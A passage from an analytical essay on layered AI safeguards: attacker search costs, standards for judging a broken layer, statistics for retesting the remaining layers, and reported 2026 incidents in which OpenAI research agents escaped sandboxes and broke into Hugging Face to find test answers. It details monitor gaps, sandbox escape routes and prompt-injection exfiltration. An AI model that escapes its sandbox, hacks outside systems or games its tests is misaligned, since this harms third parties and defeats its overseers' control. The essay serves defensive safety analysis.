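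Zeshen is right about the principle, but Delaney is right that a budget forces the choice, and Anthropic's experience supports both. In the exercise with the malicious prompt, Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as blocking outgoing traffic, would have worked. Adding more classifiers that judged the same instructions would have helped little. But Anthropic also describes an attack in which files got out even though the sandbox for its Claude Cowork product worked as designed. The sandbox had to allow traffic to Anthropic's own service, and an attacker could use that route. Anthropic reports that the widely used isolation software in its products has been dependable, and that the part that failed was a traffic filter it had built itself.

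A strong layer is therefore very useful on the path it covers, but the developer still needs other safeguards on the paths it leaves open. Delaney's argument gives good reason not to count five weak classifiers as five safeguards against an expert, but it doesn't show that a developer can build a layer strong enough to be the only safeguard.

### Making failed attempts costly

All the search figures so far assume that attackers can fail as often as they like. Delaney lists delay, warning and added cost among the reasons for having layers, and these can matter even when a layer is unlikely to stop an expert permanently.

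Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to a ban with probability *d*. Then

P(success before a ban) = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* at 0.1%, an attacker whom nobody ever bans will eventually succeed. If 1% of failures lead to a ban, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is 9.1%. If 10% do, the chance is about 1%. An attacker can open new accounts, but would need about 11 accounts on average to succeed in the first case and 101 in the second.

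Bans are more effective when attackers have to beat all the layers at once. If 10% of failed attempts lead to a ban, the search that takes 3,000 tries uses up about 300 accounts, which a determined group could perhaps obtain. The search that takes a billion tries uses up about 100 million accounts, which no group could realistically obtain. Each layer added to the second search causes more failures, which give defenders more chances to catch the attacker.

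Anthropic's own tests give attackers many attempts and let them practice on the exact scenarios. Anthropic says real attackers usually have neither advantage, partly because repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. This is a fair reason to expect fewer successes in practice, but Anthropic doesn't give the detection rate needed to calculate how many fewer.

Detection doesn't stop attackers from practicing elsewhere, because the developer never sees those failures. It also works badly against some prompt injections. A hostile instruction on a public web page may reach thousands of agents, each working for an innocent user. If 1,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying, there is a 63% chance that at least one obeys. Writing one page gives the attacker all 1,000 attempts, and there may be no attacker's account to ban.

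A successful attack may not look suspicious afterward either. Anthropic notes that when an injected instruction leads an agent to send data out, the log may show only a successful, authorized request, so it prefers to inspect material before the agent acts on it. One layer can also make it harder for another to detect an attack. For example, the virtual machine that contained Claude Cowork also prevented customers' security software from seeing what the agent was doing inside.

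AI may also help attackers recover from bans. Anthropic tested models without their refusal training on simulated influence operations, in which platforms sometimes suspended accounts. Opus 4.8 did noticeably better than earlier models, mainly because it recovered better from suspensions and similar setbacks. The fully trained versions of the models refused the task almost immediately, so this concern applies mostly to models whose safeguards have failed or that never had any.

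Bans also leave the attacker with whatever the lost account helped to discover. A repair can make that knowledge useless. In the three-layer example, suppose the developer changes all the layers after every 500 tries, so that earlier solutions stop working. An attacker who can solve the layers separately then has to find all three solutions within one period, which happens in about 1.4% of periods. The average search rises from 3,000 tries to about 35,000. With changes every 100 tries, it rises to about 665,000. The same repairs would not change the average for a single layer, because an attacker who hasn't yet found a solution has no progress to lose. Rapid repair restores much of the value of having several layers, even against an attacker who can solve them one at a time.

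The example assumes that every repair works completely and creates no new weakness. Real repairs fall short of that, but they can help a lot. In a test that gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic found that its original safeguards for web browsing reduced successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. Improved safeguards reduced them to 1.4%. These are shares of all the attacks the model encountered, so a persistent attacker might still have succeeded in many more than 1.4% of the environments. If a repair blocks only the reported technique, the attacker can also switch to a close variation.

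Attackers can also search faster than developers can fix a safeguard. At one try per minute, an attacker makes 500 tries in a little over eight hours and 3,000 in about two days. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with an improved classifier nearly three weeks after withdrawing the model. Taking a model offline stops the search while the developer works on a fix, but a developer who wants to keep the service running has to notice the attacker within the first few hundred failures.

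## Worst-case standards for one layer and for the whole stack

Some people conclude that one demonstrated break is enough to reject a safeguard, because attackers look for whatever gets through. Others accept that individual layers fail and require only that the whole stack withstand the worst an attacker can do. Many industrial risk assessors would instead judge the system by its expected harm. The right standard for a particular layer depends mostly on how the developer argues that the system is safe.

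### When one counterexample is enough

Researchers working on future AI systems apply the strictest standard most openly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI that runs a high-security vault containing a diamond. For each plan, the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But the video would look just as good if a thief replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore want a training method that makes the AI report honestly whether the diamond is still there.

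They search for one by playing a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which it fails. The builder might start by training the AI on questions that people can answer confidently, hoping that it will also be honest about harder ones. The breaker points out that this training could produce an imitator, an AI that gives whatever answer a person watching the video would give. An imitator does perfectly in training, but it reports that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering is good enough to fool a person. The builder then has someone operate the vault and label what really happened, including tricks that a viewer would miss. The breaker replies with an imitator of a more careful viewer, who checks for every trick a human operator could think of. This imitator would still miss tampering that relied on physics no person understood.

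The builder has to abandon a method as soon as the breaker finds such a case. The builder can object that the case is inconsistent, or that the training would produce an honest AI, but not that the case is rare. The breaker must show that the AI's answer is clearly wrong, and that the AI understood the question and knew the right answer.

Christiano and colleagues also consider installing many independent sensors that watch one another, an approach very like defense in depth. They think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because it may stop working once an AI can carry out sufficiently complex plans. They also see a world that needs more and more sensors to guard against its own AI as dangerously unstable. They fear that a method suited to today's systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another. They also expect the worst case to be quicker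 to study, because researchers can work with simple imagined situations instead of waiting for experiments.

There are good reasons to use a worst-case standard when choosing what to research. A researcher who abandons an idea on paper loses some time, whereas withdrawing a product can cut off millions of users, as happened with Fable 5. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* states that ARC could describe a failure for every training method it had thought of, but that these situations may or may not arise in practice. Applying ARC's standard to a product could therefore mean rejecting it over failures that never happen.

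Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument for strictness comes from computer security, so it is closer to the problem of a deployed system. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a security expert explains how to protect a file of passwords. A cautious programmer might encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the computer. The expert objects that the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may find a way to make it do that. Hiding seven keys in seven places hardly helps, since anyone who has found two of them can probably read the whole disk. She would store only a *one-way hash* of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a password but not to recover it.

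The expert wants the main defense to be "unassailable". She compares a series of weaker defenses to twenty amateur codes applied in sequence, which an intern at the US National Security Agency cracks in an afternoon. She would also keep attackers from reading the disk, in case the hash turns out to be weak. If someone reads the disk anyway, that layer has failed but the stored passwords are still scrambled. Yudkowsky is therefore strict about the main defense and fairly relaxed about its backups. The strict standard is hard to apply to a chatbot, because refusal training and classifiers are not as well understood as a one-way hash.

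### Which reasons apply to a deployed system

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people confuse several reasons for assuming the worst. He wrote about research, but his list of reasons also helps with judging a break in a safeguard.

| Reason to assume the worst | Does it apply to a deployed safeguard? |
|---|---|
| Somebody is searching for the failure | Yes, up to the amount of searching they can afford |
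| Most of the possibilities are bad | Yes, but what matters is how common failures are, so one example proves little |
| A solution to the hardest case also works in easier ones | Mainly when choosing what to build |
| Effort makes the most difference in certain scenarios | No |
| Many unlikely failures add up | Yes, when estimating the total risk |
| People tend to be too optimistic | Yes, as a reason to raise the estimate |

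The difference between the top two rows matters most. Shlegeris illustrates it with the training of an advanced AI. The training process has no goal of producing a hostile model, so if half of the models it might produce were safe, the developer would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. But a model that is already hostile chooses its actions deliberately. If one action in a million would get past its overseers, the model may find that one, so it matters little that the other 999,999 would fail.

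How much a safeguard's failure matters therefore depends on who encounters it. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in response to one odd phrasing in a million. People with innocent questions will use that phrasing about once in a million times, but someone who knows it and wants the advice can get it every time.

Shlegeris's example of solving the hardest case is cryptography, where researchers assume an eavesdropper reads every message, even though usually nobody does. A method that works under this assumption also works when nobody is listening. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than a realistic one. Both points help a designer, but neither shows that failing under an assumption that doesn't hold in actual use makes a deployed system unsafe.

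The row about effort concerns a different decision, which is what scenarios to work on. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of solving a problem follows an S-shaped curve, steepest in the middle. On that curve, a project that raises a 50% chance of success to 60% would raise a 1% chance only to about 1.5%, and a 99% chance to about 99.3%. A researcher who thinks success is likely should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than expected, where extra effort achieves more. This is sound advice about where to work, but it isn't evidence about how likely the bad scenarios are. Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits with the distinction, separates when to believe that things will go badly from when to focus on the cases where they do. Only reasons to believe that things will go badly should change anyone's confidence in a deployed system.

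Many unlikely failures can add up to a substantial risk. Shlegeris thinks it improbable that a terrorist would join the team that labels training data, but guesses that there are about 100 equally plausible scenarios. If each had a 0.5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 39%. So a break that looks far-fetched on its own may still be worth repairing, although the combined risk isn't a reason to reject the system because of that break.

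### Letting a layer fail while the stack holds

Under the *single-failure criterion*, a long-standing rule in the US regulation *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, designers must assume that any one component of a safety system fails and show that the system can still do its job. If cooling the reactor takes one pump, the plant needs at least two. The regulation counts all the failures that result from one occurrence as a single failure, so two pumps on the same power supply don't satisfy the criterion.

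The single-failure criterion is practical because it leaves designers with few cases to check. A stack of six layers can lose one layer in six ways and two or more in 57 ways. The criterion covers a combination of failures only when a single event causes all of them, so two unrelated failures on the same day can defeat a system that fully complies.

Designers also have to recognize which failures could have a common cause. NRC's *Item C-13* records a safety concern that began with identical components working in nearly identical conditions. It later grew to include sensors shared by the control and protection systems, failures that set off further failures, and single faults with several effects. According to the entry, the criterion cannot be used to predict the probabilities and consequences of these cases. The regulation's definition seems to cover many of them already, but a designer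 can plan only for a shared cause that somebody has thought of. The NRC concludes from operating experience and risk studies that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems.

An AI developer could adopt a similar rule and require the stack to keep the risk below a stated limit with any one layer missing. This would be a reasonable minimum, but it would protect less against attackers than against accidents. Two unrelated pumps rarely fail on the same day, whereas an attacker who gets past one layer immediately attacks the next, which makes a second failure more likely when the stack has no layer to spare.

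Cryptographers can sometimes do better by using a *combiner*, which joins two or more components so that the result is secure if any one of them is. In a *key exchange*, for example, two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection. A hybrid exchange uses two different methods, each of which produces a secret, and calculates the final key from both secrets. If the hybrid is properly designed, an attacker who learns one of the secrets still can't work out the key.

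An unusually complete break of SIKE, a key-exchange method intended to resist quantum computers, tested this design in 2022. SIKE had survived several rounds of a US government competition for new standards. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the secret key of its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Google and Cloudflare had tried that version on real web traffic in 2019, but only in combination with X25519, an established method. Anyone who had recorded those connections could now break the SIKE part but would still have to break X25519. The connections lost their extra protection against future quantum computers, which may be able to break X25519, but kept all the protection they would have had without SIKE. Knowing only that SIKE was broken was therefore not enough to judge the security of the hybrid.

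A combiner guarantees that the stack is at least as strong as its strongest component, but not that the components' strengths multiply, as Antoine Joux showed in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions* (2004). Joux studied hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint. An attacker defeats such a function by finding a *collision*, two messages with the same fingerprint. With a 128-bit fingerprint, this takes about 2^64 attempts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of messages. Joining the fingerprints from two such functions gives 256 bits, so one would naturally expect a collision to take about 2^128 attempts.

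Joux found that about 2^70 attempts are enough to find two messages that have the same fingerprint under each function if one of the functions processes messages block by block, as the common ones did. The attacker looks for two different opening blocks that leave this function in the same internal state, which takes about 2^64 attempts, and then repeats the search from that state. After 64 rounds, the attacker can choose either block at each of 64 positions. The 64 × 2^64 = 2^70 attempts therefore produce 2^64 messages that all have the same fingerprint under this function. Among so many messages, there is a good chance that two also have the same fingerprint under the other function.

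The other function should have made the attack 2^64 times harder, but it made it only about 64 times harder. This can happen even if the other function has no flaw and shares nothing with the first. The attacker gains by finishing most of the work on one function before starting on the other, much as someone attacking an AI system gains by solving its layers separately. Joining the two functions still did no harm, since any collision in the joined fingerprint is also a collision in each function. A developer who can show that a stack works as a combiner has therefore shown that it is as good as its best layer, which is a much weaker result than showing that the miss rates multiply.

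For AI safeguards, this modest guarantee has a useful average-case version. If a stack blocks a request whenever any layer flags it, a harmful request succeeds only by passing every layer. So for any one population of attempts, the stack's miss rate can't be higher than the lowest miss rate among its layers. Three layers with miss rates of 10%, 5% and 2% together miss at most 2%, whatever weaknesses they share. If a break makes the 2% layer useless, the ceiling rises to 5%. These ceilings are much higher than the product rule's 0.01%, but they don't assume that the layers fail independently. They do assume that nobody has weakened one layer to accommodate another, and that the miss rates come from the same population of attempts.

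The worst-case version offers much less assurance for AI. It would apply if at least one layer stopped every attempt in the stated class by itself. As far as anyone knew, X25519 was such a component, but developers can rarely claim that a classifier is one. A stack with no perfect layer could still survive the worst case if at least one layer caught each attempt. Only attacks on the complete stack could provide good evidence of that.

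### Judging the system by expected harm

In *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts begin with events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and trace the sequences of further failures that could follow. They estimate the probability of each sequence and add up the results, without a fixed rule about how many failures to allow. In an MIT lecture on nuclear safety, Kadak (2008) divides the assessment into three levels: damage to the reactor core, release from the containment building, and effects on public health. His objectives are one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation and one large early release per 100,000 years.

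Under this approach, the evaluator estimates how much harm a break adds rather than treating the break as fatal or harmless in itself. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests a year for help with fraudulent letters and its safeguard stack misses 0.1% of them, so it helps write 100 letters. A break that doubles the miss rate adds another 100. If each letter costs its victims $500 on average, the break costs them $50,000 a year. The developer can compare that figure with the cost of repairing the safeguard or withdrawing the service.

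A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, defends companies that think this way. They would like to lose less money to fraud each year, but they decline the elaborate precautions that security experts recommend because the losses are a tiny part of their costs. The commenter notes that such a company would fail if its losses grew a hundredfold, but considers that unlikely. Accepting some fraud seems reasonable for a business whose losses are frequent enough to measure and small enough to survive. It would be a mistake if the number or skill of the fraudsters suddenly increased, a possibility the commenter also raises.

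The estimate is much weaker for rare and severe harms. Suppose ten capable groups a year each try once to get help with a biological weapon. If the stack misses 0.1% of such attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% a year. If the true miss rate is 5%, the chance is 40%. The developer may have no good evidence about which rate is closer, because nearly all the attempts it has observed came from less capable people. Estimating expected deaths also requires a guess about how many people could die.

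MIRI's dialogue shows how misleading an average failure rate can be when an opponent chooses the input. A program that accepts one kilobyte of data has roughly 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, a computer trying a billion random inputs every second would probably not find one before the end of the universe. A test on random inputs would therefore show a failure rate of zero, even though an attacker who understands the program might find a bad input in an afternoon.

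Expected harm is in principle the most general of the three standards, because it includes attackers as long as the estimate uses the right probabilities. To get those probabilities, an evaluator would need to know which attackers will come, how long they will search and what they will find. If the probabilities are guesses, the total can still look precise, and readers may not notice that nobody has tested the layer that matters most.

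Nuclear regulators have dealt with this weakness by keeping fixed rules alongside the estimates. NRC's draft guide *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* cites the agency's policy of encouraging wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. But Kadak describes five conditions for changing a plant's license, and only one is that estimated risk rise only slightly, if at all. The change must also comply with regulations and preserve both defense in depth and safety margins, and the operator must monitor the results. An NRC review comparing several industries likewise describes risk assessment as a complement to fixed safety analysis, not a replacement.

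The agency also found it hard to replace the single-failure criterion with something based on probabilities. In 2005 an NRC advisory committee agreed with the staff that it was too early to choose an alternative. According to a 2006 NRC notice, the Commission had directed the staff to include work on alternatives in its plans for new reactor rules. Nuclear analysts had decades of failure records by then, and most of the accidents they studied did not involve anyone trying to defeat the safeguards. AI developers have far fewer records and do face such attempts, so they have even more reason to keep some fixed requirements.

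### A proof that some prompt always gets through

Any worst-case requirement has to limit what the opponent can do, or it would be impossible to meet. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every harmful prompt. The announcement, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, concludes that there will always be some way to make an AI disregard its rules.

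*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) uses "guardrails" to cover every kind of layer, from filtered training data to monitoring, so if its result holds for one classifier, it holds for the whole stack. The paper begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. There are infinitely many prohibited prompts, because putting a harmless sentence in front of a prohibited prompt makes a longer one.

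The proof adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns the length of the shortest program that can print a given prompt. For any number *n*, only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. Infinitely many prohibited prompts therefore need a program longer than *n* bits.

Now suppose a checker could prove this fact about some particular prompt. A program could then search through all the prohibited prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The program barely gets longer as *n* grows. If *n* is a million, writing it down takes only 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes, say, 10,000 bits, then a program of 10,020 bits prints a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. That is a contradiction, so for large *n* the checker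 can't prove the fact about any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev then concludes, in a single sentence, that some prompts will evade any policy, and that step is doubtful. The proof shows that a checker can't establish how long a program must be to print certain prompts, but a guardrail can block them without that information. By Vassilev's own definition, the policy deems the prompts in the proof unacceptable and blocks them. A system that refuses everything also has a finite set of guardrails, and no prompt gets past it. The claim therefore requires at least one further assumption, that the system answers some requests, and the proof doesn't use it.

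His extension to real systems has a further problem. These systems accept only prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. For a large enough *n*, no prompt needs a program longer than *n* bits, so the statement the checker has to prove is false. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because a checker can't prove a false statement, which is logically correct but doesn't show a weakness in the checker.

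The broader claim is probably still true of any system useful enough to answer a wide range of questions. Vassilev gives a more ordinary reason for this: people can express a harmful intention in practically limitless ways, while developers write a limited number of rules. Years of successful jailbreaks support his claim better than the theorem does. He also notes that the proof gives attackers no method, and it includes no estimate of how long they would have to search.

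That omission matters for choosing a standard. A stack is a finite set of guardrails too, so if every such set has some prompt that defeats it, no system can meet a standard that allows for an unlimited attacker. A stack that took a government ten years to defeat would fail, as would one that a teenager defeated in an hour. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) accepts a similar conclusion. It argues that traditional safety engineering depends on listing the situations a system may face, that people use AI precisely where nobody can list them, and that therefore no system is both AI and "safety-critical". One of its proposals is to limit AI systems' capabilities until verification becomes feasible. That might be wise for some uses, but the standard behind the argument seems stricter than the one engineers apply elsewhere. For example, a nuclear plant can have an objective of one core-damage accident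 in 10,000 years rather than none.

### Saying how strong the opponent is

Cryptographers avoid this problem by stating how much work an attack would take. An attacker with unlimited computing power could break an ordinary cipher with a 128-bit key by trying every key, but at a billion billion keys per second this would take about ten trillion years. A shortcut that reduced the time to a week would be a serious break, while one that reduced it to a trillion years would matter only to specialists.

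NIST's announcement reaches much the same conclusion. Vassilev recommends that developers constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails and limit the damage when something gets through. His goal is for finding an exploit to take more resources than attackers have. He also speaks of making attacks financially prohibitive, which is slightly different. A thief will be deterred if an attack costs more than it earns, but someone who wants to kill people rather than make money may not be.

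A usable worst-case standard for an AI stack might require that no team of five experts without inside access, given $50,000, 100 accounts and three months, can obtain complete instructions for a specified weapon. These numbers are invented, but a developer that published real ones would settle many disputes in advance. If two outsiders obtained the instructions in a week, the stack would have failed. If a team succeeded only with a stolen copy of the classifiers, the stack would still meet the standard, but the developer would have learned something about how the stack could fail.

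The standard should count the cost of using an attack, which can be far less than the cost of discovering it. A jailbreak that cost a laboratory $2 million to find lies outside the class above until somebody publishes it. After that, a team with $50,000 can use it, and the stack fails even though its layers haven't changed. The numbers also go out of date as attack tools improve, so a developer has to review them even if nobody has reported a break.

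### Which layers need a worst-case standard

Once a developer has named the opponent, they can find out which layers have to withstand it by removing each layer in turn and checking whether the argument for the system's safety still works. A layer needs a worst-case standard if the argument fails without it. Otherwise, an average-case standard is enough, because the argument already allows for the layer's failure.

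Suppose a developer argues that nobody in the stated class can obtain instructions for making a pathogen because an output classifier checks every answer before the user sees it. The model also has refusal training, which reduces the number of harmful answers that reach the classifier. The argument depends on the classifier, so a single break of it by someone in the class refutes the argument. Breaking the refusal training doesn't refute it, although the classifier then has more to catch. The same kind of layer can be essential in one system and optional in another. For an agent in a sandbox with no outside connection, the argument may depend on the sandbox, with a monitor as a backup.

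The test needs some adjustment for less serious harms. A developer who claims only that few fraudulent letters get out can tolerate occasional misses, even by an essential layer. But if someone finds a repeatable way past the layer, it no longer works against anyone who knows that method. The worst-case requirement for these harms is therefore that nobody in the stated class can find such a method.

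The test also applies to anything the layers share. A developer may be able to do without either of two classifiers but not without their shared base model, so a weakness in that model counts as the loss of both classifiers. The developer should also write the argument down before anyone reports a break, because afterward it is too easy to decide that the broken layer was never essential.

A layer can also become essential when another one fails. Suppose the argument for a stack of three layers works as long as any two of them hold. No layer is essential at first, so the developer can reasonably judge each one by its average miss rate. If a researcher then breaks one, the argument still works, but only if both of the others hold. Those two now have to meet a worst-case standard, and the developer may have tested only their average miss rates.

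## Testing the layers that remain

After a confirmed break in one layer, a developer needs to know how well the other layers stop the attempts that get past it. Older test results rarely show this, because testers usually measure each layer separately or stop recording once one layer has blocked an attempt. The developer has to test again, and must first decide what to assume about the failed layer.

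### Assuming the broken layer is gone

The safest assumption is that the broken layer is absent, even if a repair is ready, because the repair may block only the reported technique. If the other layers hold without that layer, the quality of the repair matters much less.

The developer should also check that the other layers are running on the path in question. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse once customers have the model. A classifier that protects customers may therefore be missing from a research cluster.

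Testers then run the same class of attempts against each remaining layer. They vary the technique that beat the broken layer and aim it at a range of harmful goals, rather than using the developer's standard collection of harmful requests. Running the standard collection with the broken layer switched off would give only the next layer's ordinary miss rate. The developer needs its conditional miss rate, which is how often it misses attempts that have beaten the broken layer. Tests of each layer alone can't provide that rate.

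Suppose testers send the same 1,000 attempts to two layers, and layer A misses 100 while layer B misses 50. If the testers keep only these totals, they can't tell how many attempts both layers missed. B's conditional miss rate could be anywhere from 0%, if there was no overlap, to 50%, if A also missed all 50 of the attempts that B missed. The product rule is correct only if the overlap is five, which makes the rate 5%. Running more separate tests would only make the two totals more precise. To find the overlap, the testers have to record both layers' results for each attempt.

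Ordinary operation doesn't record how every layer would judge each request, because once one layer blocks a request, the later layers never see it. During a test, the developer can delay blocking until every layer has judged the attempt. The results below are invented and cover 300 attempts that all got past a broken layer.

| Output classifier | Monitor | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Caught it | Caught it | 270 |
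| Caught it | Missed it | 24 |
| Missed it | Caught it | 3 |
| Missed it | Missed it | 3 |

The classifier missed 2% of these attempts and the monitor missed 9%. Multiplying the two rates predicts that 0.18% would get past both, but 1% did. The monitor missed three of the six attempts that got past the classifier, so its conditional miss rate appears to be 50%. Six attempts are too few for a good estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

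A better estimate takes a lot of testing. If the classifier misses 2% of attempts, testers need about 7,500 that beat the broken layer to get 150 that also beat the classifier. The last layers therefore tend to have the least evidence behind them, although the developer relies on them when everything else has failed. Testers can save effort by deliberately searching for attempts that beat the classifier. The results then apply to a more skilled attacker than average, which is probably what the developer wants if the monitor has to meet a worst-case standard.

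Recording each layer's verdict separately on a fixed list of attempts doesn't show what happens after a block, when a person may rephrase the request or an agent may look for another route. The developer therefore also needs to attack the whole stack end to end, with the broken layer disabled. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment supports this step, since their complete stack let through more attacks than the separate measurements predicted.

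If the stack depends on people responding to alerts, the test has to include those people. A monitor stops a theft only if a person or an automatic control acts on its alert in time. A response that takes an hour can stop a theft that takes a day, but not one that takes a minute. Testers should therefore count an alert as a success only when it leads to action before the harm occurs.

The log should show, for every attempt, which layers caught it, when, and which one stopped it. If one layer stopped nearly all the attempts, the developer has something close to a single safeguard, however many layers are running, and should judge that layer accordingly.

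### How many clean trials are enough

Testers will often find no misses at all, which doesn't mean that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate that the result reasonably allows:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 150 trials without a miss, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the layer misses no more than 2% of attempts. After 300, the limit falls to 1%. The confidence level means that if the layer missed more than 1% of attempts, at least 95% of 300-trial tests would record at least one miss. The layer's true miss rate could be far below the limit.

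A single miss makes the same claim considerably more expensive to support.

| Misses found | Trials needed to support 2% | Trials needed to support 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 300 |
| One | about 240 | about 475 |
| Two | about 315 | about 630 |

The developer has to choose a row before testing. Suppose a team plans 300 trials, extends the test to 475 if it finds one miss, and extends it again to 630 if it finds two. A layer with a true miss rate of 1% would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. Repairing the layer partway through is worse, because the count has to start again.

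It would also be wrong to run 150 clean trials on each of two layers and multiply 2% by 2% to claim a joint miss rate of 0.04%. Without evidence about how much the layers' misses overlap, those results support only a joint miss rate of at most 2%. Testing the assembled stack avoids this problem, since 300 clean end-to-end trials support a joint miss rate of at most 1% whether or not the layers share a weakness. The developer still needs the log to see which layer worked in each trial.

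The trials also have to be different enough to count separately. If testers write *m* variants of each idea, and *r* is the correlation between the results of variants of the same idea, a common approximation from survey statistics is

effective number of trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With 30 ideas, ten variants of each and a correlation of 0.5 between results for variants of the same idea, the 300 trials provide about as much evidence as 55 independent ones. The upper limit they support for the miss rate rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If the layer treats all variants of an idea alike, the 300 trials are equivalent to 30, and the limit is about 10%.

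Test results don't cover kinds of attempts that nobody tested, however many trials the testers run. Suppose a developer's tests support an upper limit of 1% on a layer's miss rate, but one real attempt in ten is in a language the testers never tried. If the layer misses all of those, its overall miss rate could be as high as 10.9%.

When the attempts come from the model itself, as in a sandbox test, the model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this "eval-awareness" alongside the wider question of whether results from fixed tests hold elsewhere. Three hundred well-behaved runs provide little evidence about the sandbox if the model never tried to leave it, because only runs with an escape attempt test the sandbox.

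The results can then go into the Bayesian calculation for a shared weakness. A developer under pressure to restore a service may be unable to finish 300 good trials, but it can run fewer and report the number honestly. Thirty clean trials support a limit of about 10%, which is weak but much better than assuming without any test that the next layer will hold.

### OpenAI's escapes in July and September

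Agents at OpenAI escaped from isolated research environments in July 2026 and again in September. The sandbox failed both times, but the layers behind it were in very different condition each time.

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which was responsible for much of what followed. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals of hacking tasks to see their full abilities. The company says in its technical report that the agents also ran without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its products. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), but they did not run on these evaluations, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

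The remaining layers were the sandbox, ordinary security monitoring and the staff who responded to its alerts. The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in a shared software service. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test tasks.

OpenAI had already received warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission and exchange messages through the shared service. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage and another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the service offline and closed the known routes. It restarted the evaluations on July 7, and by July 8 agents were on the internet again.

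In this situation, a developer should assume the broken layer is gone. Before restarting, OpenAI could have asked what would stop the agents if they got out of the sandbox again. The main remaining safeguard was a security tool whose June alert had not led anyone to stop the run. This is easier to see in hindsight, since the people handling the July 5 alert did not realize what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

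The alert that exposed the activity came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know of the breach until a week after it happened.

In September a model in a training run got past network filtering and reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. This time a monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, NDTV Profit reports. Business Today adds that the team could investigate while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning.

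| Layer | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and product safeguards | Reduced or off | Not reported; research runs often omit product safeguards |
| Sandbox and network limits | Failed | Failed |
| Monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions | Off | Flagged the breach within 15 minutes |
| Ordinary security monitoring | Raised early alerts, but none during the Hugging Face breach | Not reported |
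| Human response | Let the run continue in June; restarted it on July 7 | Began three minutes after the alert |

In September, the second layer limited the event but didn't prevent it. The model reached the internet, and up to 18 minutes passed before anyone looked. In July, the agents took more than a day to get from their escape to Hugging Face's systems, so a response within 18 minutes would probably have come before they got there. But it might have been too slow to stop an agent from sending a stolen password to an outside server.

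The next response could also be slower. As of October, OpenAI's monitors checked this kind of training run whenever an agent finished a turn or summarized its earlier work. The company was still moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. During a very long turn, an escaped agent might have much more than 15 minutes before the next check.

The September incident was a real test of the monitor because nobody had chosen the event in advance. But it was only one test, and the public knows about it partly because the monitor worked. If the monitor had missed another escape, OpenAI might not know about it. The incident therefore shows that the monitor can catch a live escape but gives little idea of how often it does.

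After the July incident, OpenAI tested some of the product safeguards that had been off. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from its products made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. Its automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording OpenAI tested.

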